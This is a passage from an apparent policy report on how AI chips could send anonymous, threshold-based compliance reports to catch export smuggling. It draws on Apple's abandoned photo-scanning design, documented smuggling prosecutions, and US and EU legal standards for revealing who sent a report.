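Threshold secret sharing splits a secret into pieces so that five of them, say, reveal it and four reveal nothing. Shamir's method hides the secret in a polynomial. For a threshold of five, the chip would use

$$p(x) = K + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4,$$

where $K$ is a key that decrypts the chip's identity. Each flagged report would yield one point on the curve. Five points fix the curve and therefore $K = p(0)$. With four points, every possible value of $K$ fits some curve. The chip would derive the coefficients from its own secret and the month, so that all its points in that month lay on the same curve.

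The regulator would still have to know which shares belong together. In the running example, it would collect about 327,000 shares over 30 days, and there are about $3 \times 10^{25}$ ways to choose five of them. Shares therefore need a linking tag, though it could appear only on flagged reports, as in glitch protection. The chip would also have to prove that each share was genuine, since a smuggler could gain by sending invalid ones.

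### Apple's threshold of 30 matches

Apple designed the best-known system that applies secret sharing to evidence. It would have searched iCloud photo libraries for known images of child sexual abuse. According to Apple's threat-model review (Apple, 2021), each device would compute a fingerprint called a NeuralHash for every photo being uploaded to iCloud and compare it with an encrypted list, without learning the result. The device would upload an encrypted voucher with each photo, and Apple could decrypt the matching vouchers only after an account passed a set number of matches.

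*The Apple PSI System* (Bhowmick, Boneh and colleagues, 2021) describes the cryptography. Each match gives the server a usable share, and more than the threshold number of shares unlocks the data attached to the matching photos. Devices would also send some synthetic matches, which look real to the server but do not count towards the threshold. Apple therefore could not tell that an account had, for instance, 12 real matches.

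Apple expected to set the threshold at 30 matches, to keep the chance of wrongly flagging any given account below one in a trillion. It had found 3 false matches in 100 million ordinary photographs but assumed a rate of one in a million to be safe. If errors are independent, a threshold of 30 would meet the target even for a library of five million photos. Once an account reached the threshold, Apple would check the images with a second, independent fingerprint, and human reviewers would then look at low-resolution copies before anyone reported the user. Each entry on the list also had to come from at least two child-safety organisations under different governments.

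Two differences make the design hard to copy for chips. First, Apple's system hid the evidence about a known account, while an anonymous chip report hides the owner and shows the evidence. Second, whether a photo matched depended only on the photo and the list, so cryptography could ensure that a share was released only for a match. Whether a reply is slow depends on the regulator's clock, so the timing server would have to release the share, and operators would have to trust it to do so only for slow replies.

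Apple never switched the system on. EFF, a digital-rights group, delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures, and Apple postponed the plan later in 2021 and cancelled it in December 2022. Apple (2023) explained its decision in an August 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety campaign. It argued that scanning every user's stored content would create new routes for data thieves, and that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance. It added that users could not be sure that nobody had repurposed the tool to look for political activity. Apple also mentioned innocent people caught by other platforms' scans.

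Most of these objections have little to do with the threshold of 30, which limited how often Apple would wrongly accuse someone. Critics were at least as worried about who could change the list. A chip regulator could similarly change what counts as an anomaly, for instance to include a legal use it disliked. Five flags would then show only that an operator had engaged in that use five times.

Apple has since faced pressure from the other side as well. In July 2026 a judge dismissed a lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud, saying that protecting children was a job for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). West Virginia's separate suit is continuing in state court (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026).

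### When errors come together

Apple's one-in-a-trillion figure and the 12 chips in the running example both depend on errors being independent. Open Privacy criticized Apple's numbers in *ftpsi parameters*, objecting that outsiders knew nothing about the 100 million test photos and that NeuralHash might not treat all images alike.

In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) computed Apple's NeuralHash for several sets of 202,599 images and looked for collisions, meaning different pictures with the same hash. They found none among pictures without people, 12 among celebrity faces and 270 among heavily blurred faces. The first collision between unblurred faces came after about 70,000 images, whereas an ideal hash of that length should need about 280 trillion. Apple reproduced the results. The researchers compared the photos with each other and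 not with Apple's list of known child abuse images, so their figures do not show how many accounts Apple would have wrongly flagged. They accept that requiring several independent matches can greatly reduce false accusations. But a library full of faces could produce several false matches for the same reason, so those matches might not be independent.

Networks can cause the same problem for chips. Suppose a routing fault delays every reply from a data centre with 20,000 compliant chips for five days. All 20,000 reach five flags. Diverted chips then make up only about 5% of the chips over the threshold, which is worse than the 8% when the threshold is a single flag.

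Errors that persist on the same chips do more damage than errors that many chips share. If the compliant chips sit in 100 data centres of about 10,000 each, and each centre has a one-day fault on a random 1% of days, the long-run average is still 12 compliant chips a month over the threshold. However, an entire data centre crosses it at once, about every 70 years. If the same 1% of compliant chips instead cause every false alarm, because their owners route traffic through a distant headquarters, the daily false-alarm rate is unchanged. But all 9,990 of those chips reach five flags within five days, and about 9% of the chips over the threshold are diverted.

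A regulator can make the count more robust by treating a chip as suspicious only if it has at least one flag in each of four consecutive weeks. If errors were independent, about 21 compliant chips would qualify, along with nearly every diverted chip. A five-day fault touches at most two of the four weeks, so no more than about 90 of the 20,000 chips in the faulty data centre would qualify. However, the rule would take four weeks to mark a diverted chip as suspicious, whereas the chip would reach five flags in about six days. The rule would also not protect the company with the distant headquarters, because its replies are slow every week.

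Linkable tokens would help the regulator confirm a shared fault, because it could see the same group of pseudonymous chips slow down and recover together. A scheme that hid everything until the fifth flag would protect privacy better, but it would also hide the pattern showing that the slowdowns were innocent.

### Complaint tallies in encrypted messaging

Messaging services face a similar counting problem. They cannot read encrypted messages, and they should not learn who wrote one just because a single recipient disliked it. *Fighting Fake News in Encrypted Messaging* (2021) introduced FACTS, the Fuzzy Anonymous Complaint Tally System, which keeps an approximate count of complaints about each message. Until the count passes a threshold, it stays hidden from the server and from everyone who has not received the message. After that, a complaint can reveal the information needed to trace the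 message's source.

*Anonymous Complaint Aggregation for Secure Messaging* (Bell and Eskandarian, 2024) criticises FACTS because its threshold is only approximate, it can identify the source of a message that nobody reported, and it does not stop one user from complaining repeatedly. The paper's system counts reports exactly, using two servers, one run by the platform and the other by an outside moderator. If a user reports the same message twice, both reports produce the same duplication tag, and the moderator's server counts only one. That server must prove to the platform's server that the count has passed the threshold before the platform can recover the report.

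Complaints from different people are closer to independent evidence than 30 slow replies from one chip over one cable. A chip regulator could borrow the duplication tag to bring its count closer to a count of separate witnesses. For example, it might count at most one flag per chip per week from each timing server, so that a broken server could not reach the threshold alone. This only helps if replies reach the servers over different networks, since a fault in the data centre's own connection would slow replies to all of them.

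Bell and Eskandarian admit that their threshold does not constrain a dishonest platform. Any recipient who works with the platform can hand over the tracing data directly, so a government that controlled one recipient's device could have the author identified after a single report. Their system also fails if the two servers collude. A chip scheme would have the same weakness if the regulator, or a partner it controlled, could open reports before the count reached the threshold.

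### Automatic opening or permission to ask

When a chip reaches the threshold, its identity could appear automatically, or the regulator could merely gain the right to ask for it.

Automatic opening prevents favouritism, because nobody can waive the threshold for a friendly company or lower it for a disliked one. If only the shares can reveal an identity, there is also no master secret for a hacker or a government to steal. But the five-day routing fault would permanently unmask 20,000 compliant chips. A government that wanted to know who ran a data centre could also abuse the system by slowing the centre's traffic for five days, which would reveal the operator.

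If five flags only allow a request to identify the chip, someone can first look for an outage or ask for the chip to be timed from a server on another network. Apple's design similarly required a second fingerprint check and human review after the 30th match, before any report. The server could also send a warning to the chip's pseudonym after three flags, which would give an honest operator time to fix its connection but also give a smuggler time to switch the chip off. The five-flag rule would still depend on the authority choosing to follow it unless cryptography also limited which reports it could open.

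A request seems clearly better than automatic exposure for slow replies, because their innocent causes often last for days and affect many chips at once. The case for automatic exposure is stronger when one key signs reports in two distant places within minutes, since no network fault can cause that. An innocent operator would probably want to know that someone had copied its key.

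## Seized chips and intelligence tips as grounds

In the best-documented chip-smuggling cases, the early leads came from people and paperwork rather than from a signal sent by a chip. For example, a seller finds a buyer's emails odd, or a logistics firm tells agents what is on its pallets. Such evidence can be much stronger than a series of slow replies from a chip, but the authority still needs a way to use a seized chip or a named site to find the relevant reports without opening everyone else's.

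### What started the known cases

Prosecutors did not say what first led agents to the company at the center of the largest US case. In the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, from March 2026, they allege that the company, in Southeast Asia, bought about $2.5 billion of servers from a US manufacturer and passed many of them on to China, including at least $510 million worth in a few weeks of spring 2025.

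Super Micro, the manufacturer, also had doubts, and its compliance staff held shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The defendants allegedly responded by arranging a "friendly" auditor and producing false leases to suggest that the buyer had room for all the servers. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reports that the compliance team counted 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the inspectors were looking at replicas. One defendant has pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Another has pleaded not guilty, and the third remains at large.

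Signed reports would probably have helped here, because an auditor who asked each server for an attestation would have caught the replicas without opening them. Anonymous daily reports might also have shown a sudden rise in failed location checks, but only if the buyers in China had let the chips report.

Anonymous reports from chips would have revealed nothing in Operation Gatekeeper, a US investigation of a network that shipped chips to China and Hong Kong, because boxed chips have no power and cannot send reports. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, reports that a logistics firm's representative told agents on May 10, 2025, that 14 pallets were in the firm's New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on the way. Two days later, an undercover agent watched workers cover Nvidia's labels with those of "SANDKYAN", apparently an invented brand. BIS detained about $30.3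 million of equipment.

In a Georgia case, the chips never left the seller. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, in the name of a Thai company. The seller said it was "odd" that nobody from that company was copied on the emails. The chipmaker could not verify the end user, and the sale fell through.

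A Singapore case began with an anonymous tip. The home affairs minister, K. Shanmugam, said the tip did not come from a foreign state and that the police then investigated independently (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam* (2025)). The police charged three men with fraud. The servers had gone from the United States to Singapore and then to Malaysia, and investigators wanted to know whether they had stayed there, according to The Star's *Servers likely containing Nvidia chips exported to Malaysia may have been bound* (2025). Location reports could have helped answer that if investigators had known which reports came from those servers.

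### What a recovered chip proves

If a seized chip still works, investigators can identify it by running an ordinary attestation and looking up its key in the registry, without opening a report.

Labels are much weaker evidence. In a companion US Department of Justice complaint, an organiser of the relabelling explains in a group chat that two stickers should cover "the barcode and NVIDIA trademark". Fox reports that BIS could not determine the part or model of 23 of the detained Nvidia boards because someone had altered their labels. With a registry of keys, agents could have powered on the boards and identified them by their keys.

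The key leads to the first buyer, who may be a shell company or know nothing about the smuggling. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) describes a Tampa firm with a property company's name that exported 400 Nvidia A100 chips through Malaysia and Thailand. In the New Jersey warehouse, agents found an invoice naming an Australian company as the buyer of 100 H200 chips, and shipping papers naming a Massachusetts retailer as a seller. These documents don't prove that either company knew where the chips were going, and a registry entry wouldn't prove it either.

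The entry may also lack an approved location. EconoTimes reports that in a Los Angeles case, the paperwork looked valid when the goods left the United States because their stated destinations needed no licence at the time. On November 16, 2026, the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This requirement should give BIS a record to check seized chips against on the routes smugglers have used most.

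Investigators must also record who has held the chip since its seizure (the chain of custody). This record matters more for a chip that can sign reports than for an ordinary exhibit, because someone could switch the chip on in an evidence room and produce new reports in the operator's name. The authority should ignore any report the chip signed after its seizure.

### Asking whether a seized chip signed a report

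A seized chip's old reports might show when it left its approved site, which its position on the day of the seizure does not. If the chip's last fast reply near Johor came on May 3 and it stopped replying afterwards, somebody probably disconnected it around then. To find those reports, the authority needs to determine only whether this chip signed each stored report.

It can do so without learning who signed the others. Suppose that each report carries the chip's identity $I$ in ElGamal encryption, a standard method. The opening authority has a secret $x$ and publishes $h = g^x$, where $g$ is a public value. The chip picks a random number $r$ and attaches

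$$c_1 = g^r, \qquad c_2 = I \cdot h^r.$$

To open the report, the authority computes $c_2 / c_1^{x} = I$. To compare the report with a seized chip whose identity is $S$, it instead picks a random non-zero number $s$ and publishes

$$D = \left(\frac{c_2}{S \cdot c_1^{x}}\right)^{s} = \left(\frac{I}{S}\right)^{s}.$$

If the seized chip signed the report, $I = S$ and $D = 1$. If another chip signed it, $D$ is a random value other than 1, which proves that the seized chip did not sign and reveals nothing else about $I$. This requires a mathematical group of prime order, which is a common choice. The authority adds a zero-knowledge proof that it used the correct $x$, so the requester can verify the result. Ishida, Emura and colleagues published a group signature with this kind of denial proof in 2016.

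A single authority that holds $x$ could still open the report in private. If several bodies each hold part of $x$, they can compute $D$ together without any of them seeing $I$.

Linkable reports offer a simpler way that would not involve the opening authority. Investigators could have the seized chip compute its EPID token for May 3 and look for a match among that day's reports. But the chip has to work, and its firmware has to allow it to compute tokens for past dates. If smugglers had tried to break in, the sealed enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose would have wiped the key needed to compute the token.

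Denial proofs can also be abused. An agency that could test one report against every entry in the running example's register would find the sender after 500,000 tests on average, without ever requesting an opening. The authority should therefore run the test only for chips in official custody. It could ask the requester to prove possession by having the chip sign a fresh number, which would prevent an agency from testing every chip in the register.

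### From one chip to the rest of its order

A recovered chip is strong evidence about the chips that sat next to it, because eight GPUs usually share one baseboard and travel together. It is weaker evidence about the rest of its order or the reseller's other customers. GPUs can also travel separately, as the inventory that the New Jersey inspectors carried listed 43 loose A100 modules as well as 91 complete H200 baseboards.

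Documents are usually what link a seizure to other shipments. BIS agents searched export filings by a New York shipping company that the network used and found a March 2025 shipment of 23 "Sandkyan Adapter Group" items to a Hong Kong logistics company. Fox concluded that these were also GPUs because they had the same false description. The inference seems good, but it depends on the odd brand name. A seizure of correctly labelled chips would be much weaker evidence of what the seller had shipped before.

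The share of an order that goes missing varies widely. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips (China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026)). According to EconoTimes, the prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers, or 57%, entered China.

Seized chips tend to come from the orders that lost the most chips. Suppose that all compromised orders are the same size, and that half lose 10% of their chips and the other half lose everything. If every diverted chip is equally likely to be seized, a seized chip has a 10 in 11 chance of coming from an order that lost everything. An authority could reasonably suspect that most of the order was diverted, unless the chip looks like an isolated theft.

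Suspicion of most of an order still does not justify opening all of it, because a random sample can show whether diversion occurred. If 10% of a large order has been diverted and the authority checks $n$ chips chosen at random, the chance of including at least one diverted chip is

$$1 - 0.9^{\,n}.$$

For 22 chips, this is about 90%. In an order of 1,000, the other 978 keep their anonymity.

| Share of the order diverted | Chips to sample for a 90% chance of including a diverted one |
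|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |

For the Taiwan order, 3 servers would have been enough. If a tenth of an order is missing, the authority gains little from sampling far more than 22 chips, since 44 would raise the chance of detection only to 99%. Smaller leaks are much harder to find this way. If only 1% is missing, the sample has to be so large that it begins to resemble a bulk opening.

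To take the sample, the authority must start with 22 register entries and find their reports, the reverse of an ordinary opening, which goes from a report to a chip. It could run the comparison test on every stored report, but traceable signatures, which Kiayias, Tsiounis and Yung introduced in 2004, are quicker. The manager of such a scheme can release a tracing value that identifies one member's signatures and nobody else's. The value would expose every report the chip has ever sent, so the authority should keep it to itself and hand over only the reports from the relevant weeks. It should also draw the 22 entries at random after the reports have arrived, or a smuggler could make sure that the chosen chips showed nothing suspicious.

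The 90% figure assumes that the authority recognises every diverted chip it samples. The location check from the running example flags 90% of diverted chips and 1% of compliant ones, so the chance that the sample contains a diverted chip and the check flags it falls to about 87%. Even if no chips in the order were diverted, there is a 20% chance that at least one of the 22 sampled chips is flagged on a given day. One flag in the sample should therefore lead the authority to look at the same chip's reports for the rest of the month, not to open more chips.

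If 2 of the 22 sampled chips turn out to be in China, the best estimate is that 9% of the order is missing, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 29%. Finding those 2 chips still gives the authority a good reason to demand that the buyer account for the rest of the order. The buyer can do this by having each remaining chip sign a number in front of an inspector.

Unmasking also affects privacy differently here than it does after an anomaly. The authority already knows who bought the order, so it learns where the chips are and when they run, not a new name. For a defence ministry, those details may be more sensitive than its name.

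### Trackers hidden in shipments

US authorities have secretly placed location trackers in some chip shipments, according to an August 2025 Reuters report carried by Nation Thailand as *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China* (2025). Two people with direct knowledge of the practice said it covers only selected shipments under investigation. In a 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large trackers on the boxes and smaller ones inside the packaging and the servers.

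Agents never need to unmask a tracker placed this way, because they know which shipment they put it in. It can also work while the servers are switched off, when a signing chip can't produce signatures. Unlike a key inside the chip, however, a tracker can be separated from the chip. One source had seen images of resellers removing trackers from Dell and Super Micro servers, and the Super Micro defendants allegedly had servers repacked in unmarked boxes.

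Shipment trackers and chip tracing would work well together. If a tracker stops in Shenzhen, the authority has strong grounds to trace the chips in that shipment, and the manufacturer can supply their keys.

It is not entirely clear whether agents need a warrant. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* argues that tracking requires a warrant or the company's consent, citing *United States v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a GPS device that agents had attached to a suspect's car. But a manufacturer can consent before the buyer takes delivery. In *United States v. Karo* (1984), agents hid a beeper in a can of ether with the consent of the informant who owned it. The Court held that delivering the can did not violate the buyers' rights, but that monitoring the beeper inside a private house without a warrant did. By analogy, Nvidia's agreement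 to put a key in a chip would not settle whether the government may use that key to learn what happens inside a customer's building, although data centres receive less protection than homes.

### When US courts trust a tip

US courts have long had to decide which tips justify a search. In 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter accusing a couple of selling drugs. The writer predicted that the wife would drive to Florida, and that the husband would fly down and drive the car back full of drugs. Officers confirmed the flight and saw the husband set off north by car the next morning. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the resulting search warrant. Earlier rulings had required police to show separately how an informant knew the facts and why anyone should believe the informant. Under the Court's new test, courts must ask whether all the circumstances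 together show a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime in a particular place.

In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled that an anonymous tip did not justify a police search. The caller had said that a young man in a plaid shirt at a certain bus stop had a gun. Officers searched a man there who matched the description and found a gun. The Court held that the tip had to be reliable in its claim of illegality, not just in its description of a person.

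In *Navarette v. California* (2014), a caller to the emergency line reported that a pickup truck had just run her off the road, and gave its number plate. Police found the truck about 18 minutes later, followed it for five minutes without seeing any bad driving, and stopped it. The Court upheld the stop by five votes to four because the caller was an eyewitness, she had called at once, and callers know that police can trace emergency calls.

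*Gates* concerned probable cause, which a search warrant requires, while the other two rulings concerned reasonable suspicion, a lower standard that is enough for a brief stop. The tip in *J.L.* did not meet even the lower standard.

Bayes' rule explains much of the difference. A detail that would be true whether or not the accusation is true doesn't change the probability of a crime. The plaid shirt was such a detail, because anyone at the bus stop could see it. Few people could know that a man would fly to Florida and drive straight back, so correctly predicting that trip suggests that the writer had inside knowledge.

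### A tip about a named data centre

Suppose BIS receives an unsigned email claiming that a data centre in Johor has sold 2,000 of its 4,000 chips to a buyer in Shenzhen. BIS confirms that the data centre exists, that the company named in the email owns it, and that it bought 4,000 chips. Under *J.L.*, these details do not corroborate the alleged sale, because a competitor could have found all of them on the company's website.

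If the email also predicts that trucks will collect 50 pallets on Thursday night and that the freight papers will call them "adapter modules", and Malaysian customs officers find exactly that, the case resembles *Gates*. If a technician phones an official hotline from a traceable number while the trucks are loading, it is closer to *Navarette*. But that ruling is a weaker basis for an opening, because the Court was considering a possibly drunk driver on a public road, while BIS could usually take a few days to check the tip.

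A hypothetical example shows how much it matters to check a tip. Suppose 1% of data centres are diverting chips, and BIS receives tips about 2% of those and false tips about 0.1% of the rest. A tip alone then raises the probability of diversion from 1% to about 17%. If BIS also finds a shipping record that is ten times as likely to exist if the tip is true than if it is false, the probability rises to about 67%.

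Even with that much evidence, the authority would not need to open reports at random. The registry lists the chips at the site, and if half of them are missing, tracing four should probably reveal it. BIS could avoid tracing by asking the operator to have its chips sign a number in front of an inspector, but this would warn a guilty operator and give it time to borrow chips.

In many cases, these rulings would guide an authority but not bind it. They interpret the Fourth Amendment, which since *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) has generally not protected foreigners' property outside the United States. A Malaysian company would have to rely on whatever protection the scheme itself gave it.

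### Tips with a motive

Agents usually tell a judge why an informant might lie. Fox notes in the affidavit that a cooperating witness, an employee of the accused president's Virginia firm, was seeking permanent residency in the United States, had no criminal record and was not cooperating for money or leniency. An opening authority should get the same kind of information about any informant whose tip supports a request.

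Companies are often well placed to notice diversion, as the Georgia seller was. By late 2024 Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit their customers in Southeast Asia, according to The Information (cited in Fortune, 2025). If the Chip Security Act's duty to report credible information became law, companies might report every doubtful customer to protect themselves, so a compulsory report should probably carry less weight than a voluntary one.

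Rewards can bring in people who would otherwise keep quiet. The US Treasury's financial-crime agency can pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties in large sanctions cases, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, as Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced it in 2025, would have created a reward programme for export controls at BIS. One worker who relabelled GPUs in New Jersey told agents he had suspected that "it was not a good thing", and knew from videos that such chips could not go to China. A large enough reward might have persuaded someone like him to come forward, though he had entered the country unlawfully and had good reason to avoid officials. A false tip earns nothing because payment depends on a successful case, but sending one takes almost no effort, so rewards will increase the number of weak tips as well as good ones.

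A competitor that sends a tip might gain even from an investigation that finds nothing, if the investigation delays a rival's purchases or reveals how many chips the rival has. The authority can remove part of this incentive by never telling the tipster what an opening revealed. It can also require a signed statement, since knowingly lying to a US federal agency is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. That threat does not deter an anonymous sender or a foreign intelligence service.

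The authority should be especially careful when a tip and an anomaly seem to confirm each other, because both could come from the same source. Someone who had extracted the key from one of a rival's chips could use it to send a report from Shanghai and then email BIS about the rival's smuggling. A seized chip or a customs record that the tipster could not have produced would be far better corroboration than any number of reports from the same key.

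### When the real source stays hidden

Intelligence services often have the best information and the strongest reasons not to explain how they got it. In 2013 Reuters reported that a unit of the US Drug Enforcement Administration was passing leads from wiretaps and intelligence intercepts to agents and telling them to conceal where the leads came from. In this practice, known as parallel construction, agents might stop a particular truck on a pretext, find drugs, and then claim the case began with the stop.

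An inspection could easily be used to hide an intelligence tip about chips. For example, an intelligence service might learn from an intercepted message that a company is diverting chips. BIS could then arrange a "routine" inspection of the company's warehouse and cite only the inspection in its request for an opening. Everything in the request would be true, but the authority could not judge whether the original source was reliable or the interception lawful. It might also count the same evidence twice if two allied services had passed on one informant's claims.

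Keeping a source secret can be justified when naming the source could get someone killed. US courts accept this to a degree. In *McCray v. Illinois* (1967), the Supreme Court allowed police to withhold an informant's name at a hearing on whether they had probable cause. But under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978), a defendant who makes a substantial showing that an officer knowingly or recklessly put a false statement in a warrant application can get a hearing, and can have the evidence thrown out if the warrant depended on the falsehood. Many lower courts apply the same rule to misleading omissions. A defendant who never suspects a hidden source, however, has no reason to ask for a hearing.

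An opening authority could close most of this gap by requiring a sworn account of how the investigation began, including the first lead, and reading it in private if necessary. How much of that account the operator should see is a separate problem. The authority should also check its own records for an earlier opening of the same chip's reports, because an agency may be tempted to hide an opening that gave it the lead. But if the agency has its own copy of the opening secret, it could identify a company, then inspect its warehouse and present the inspection as the start of the case. That earlier opening would not appear in the authority's records.

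## How much evidence an opening should require

Slow replies, seized chips and corroborated tips can all raise the probability that an operator has broken a rule. An authority has to decide how high that probability must be before it reveals a name. Courts have dealt with much the same problem for decades, because police and people who sue often need a name before they can prove their case.

### From relevance to probable cause

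The lowest standard in common use is relevance. A US agency with administrative subpoena power can demand records without first persuading a judge. Under *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), it generally has to show only that the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too vague, and the records are reasonably relevant. Supreme Court Justice Sonia Sotomayor noted in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) that such a subpoena is typically a simple form, which the official seeking the records can issue without probable cause.

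Police can learn an internet user's name with a subpoena. Section 2703 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, requires a provider that receives one to hand over the customer's name, address, connection times and means of payment, and the government need not tell the customer. If an opening authority used the same standard, relevance to an inquiry, it would have to approve nearly every request. In the running example, all 10,890 reports that the location check flags each day are relevant to an inquiry into diversion, although only 8% come from diverted chips.

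Under the reasonable suspicion standard from *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), an officer who stops someone must be able to point to specific facts about that person, not just a hunch. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), agents at Honolulu airport stopped a man who had paid $2,100 in cash for two tickets, flown to Miami for only 48 hours, checked no luggage and travelled under a name that did not match his telephone listing. Each fact could have been innocent, but the Supreme Court held that together they justified the stop. Similarly, one slow reply would not be enough to suspect a chip's operator, but slow replies in four consecutive weeks from a chip sold through a reseller that had since vanished might be.

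Police who want more than a customer's basic details, such as a log of whom the customer emailed, can ask a judge for an order under section 2703(d). They must offer "specific and articulable facts showing that there are reasonable grounds to believe" that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation. Until Congress tightened the rule in 1994, they needed only a reason to believe that the records were relevant to a legitimate inquiry. The phrase about specific facts comes from *Terry*, and courts often treat the standard as roughly equal to reasonable suspicion. However, the facts have to connect the records to an investigation and need not implicate the customer in a crime, so a witness's records can qualify. USENIX's *Section 2703(d) Court Orders* places the standard below probable cause but notes that, unlike a subpoena, the order requires a judge to examine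 the facts.

Having a judge can make a difference. In a case that reached the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, a magistrate judge found that the government had met this standard and gave it the subscriber information, but refused to give it records of where the phones had been because the magistrate thought the Constitution required a warrant for those. The appeals court disagreed in 2013, but five years later the Supreme Court largely agreed with the magistrate.

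The Fourth Amendment allows warrants only "upon probable cause", which *Illinois v. Gates* explained as a fair probability of finding evidence of a crime. This is more than reasonable suspicion but can be well short of certainty. In *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police found cocaine behind the back-seat armrest of a car carrying three men and arrested all three when nobody admitted owning it. The Court unanimously upheld the arrest of the front-seat passenger because it thought it reasonable to infer that all three were involved. If only one had been responsible and nothing else distinguished them, each arrest would have had a one-in-three chance of being right.

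### Tests for naming anonymous speakers

Around 2000, US companies were suing many people who had criticised them on internet message boards, and courts had to decide when a website or internet provider must reveal a critic's identity. *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001) became the leading case. Dendrite, which served drug manufacturers, wanted Yahoo to identify several anonymous posters. The Digital Media Law Project's *Legal Protections for Anonymous Speech in New Jersey* explains that the trial court let the company seek the names of two current or former employees but not of a third poster, John Doe No. 3, and that the appeals court agreed.

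Under the appeals court's test, the company must try to notify the poster and give them time to respond. It must identify the exact statements it objects to and produce some evidence for every element of its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of that evidence and the company's need for the name against the poster's right to speak anonymously. Dendrite failed because it had not shown that John Doe No. 3's messages harmed it.

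The higher bar seems to have deterred some lawsuits. According to Law Journal Newsletters' *Identifying Unnamed Online Speakers* (2013), plaintiffs had been filing thousands of lawsuits a year to identify internet speakers, and courts enforced the subpoenas almost automatically. Both the lawsuits and the automatic enforcement declined after *Dendrite*. The drop in lawsuits is what one would expect if many plaintiffs had only wanted the speaker's name.

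In *John Doe No. 1 v. Cahill* (2005), an anonymous writer had accused a town councilman of "an obvious mental deterioration" and called him paranoid. A lower court ordered the internet provider to name the writer because the councilman was suing in good faith. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the order, reasoning that a plaintiff who obtains the name has already won something valuable and can take revenge even after losing or dropping the lawsuit. It required the plaintiff to have enough evidence to survive a motion for summary judgment, which a judge grants when a case has nothing for a trial to decide. The court kept *Dendrite*'s notice requirement but dropped the final weighing step because it considered the evidence requirement a sufficient balance.

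The court made one exception, for public figures who sue for defamation. They must eventually prove that the writer knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was, which is very hard to do without knowing who the writer is. The court therefore required evidence from them only on the elements within their control.

An opening authority could adopt the same rule and expect a requester to show whatever can be learned without the name, for instance that the replies were slow on several days, that no outage explains the delays, and that servers on other networks got the same result. It should not expect proof that the operator sold the chip or knew where it had gone, because the requester would need the name to investigate that.

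These courts were protecting political and commercial criticism. A chip's location report is not criticism, so the First Amendment would probably not require such a high bar for chips. But the worry about what a requester can do with a name after its case fails also applies to chips, because a government that opened a report, found no violation and closed the file would still know whose cluster it was.

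### The EU judgment on linking addresses to names

The European Union's highest court has treated a name alone as much less sensitive. In France, copyright organisations collect the IP addresses (numbers that identify internet connections) of people who share pirated films and music. A public agency, once called Hadopi and now part of the regulator Arcom, then gets the subscribers' names from internet providers. It sends warnings for the first two infringements and may refer a third to prosecutors. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and three other organisations challenged the system.

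*La Quadrature du Net and Others* (C-470/21), a 2024 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, allows such a system under several conditions. Providers must keep names, IP addresses and location data in "genuinely watertight" separation. The agency may use a name only to identify a suspect and take measures against that person. If the person infringes again after warnings, a court or independent body must review the case before officials link the name to the titles of the pirated works, and that review cannot be entirely automated. An independent body must also regularly check the system for misuse and assess how reliably it detects infringements.

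In its summary of the case, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained that identifying the holder of an IP address does not usually reveal much about the person's private life, but that a growing list of the person's downloads might. The Court also expected the automated system to produce some false positives, which was one reason for the regular checks.

France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the judgment on April 30, 2026. According to its *Protecting copyright from piracy*, Arcom can link a subscriber's name to pirated works twice, to send the two warnings, but needs permission from a judge or an independent body for a third link. The French decree required neither this permission nor the separate storage of data, so the court ordered the government to change it.

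The challengers had wanted the EU court to require much more. La Quadrature du Net's *Surveillance and Hadopi* (2024) criticises the judgment for allowing mass, automated access to names for petty purposes without prior review by a court. This objection would be stronger for chips if the authority opened every flagged report, because most of the operators exposed would be compliant.

The EU court's reasoning doesn't clearly justify a low standard for chips, because opening a report does more than reveal a name. The report already contains a time, a rough position and perhaps a firmware measurement, and opening it attaches the operator's name to this data. If reports carry a monthly token, one opening attaches the name to up to 30 days of reports. This resembles the third link in the French system more than the first. The resemblance would be weaker if the authority learned only the name and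 a separate body kept the stored reports.

### Whether chips need less protection than people

The argument for a lower standard is that AI chips are industrial goods, many of which need an export licence, and that their operators are mostly companies. In *Morton Salt*, the Supreme Court said that corporations cannot claim the same right to privacy as individuals. But the Court's later decisions on inspecting businesses give this argument only partial support.

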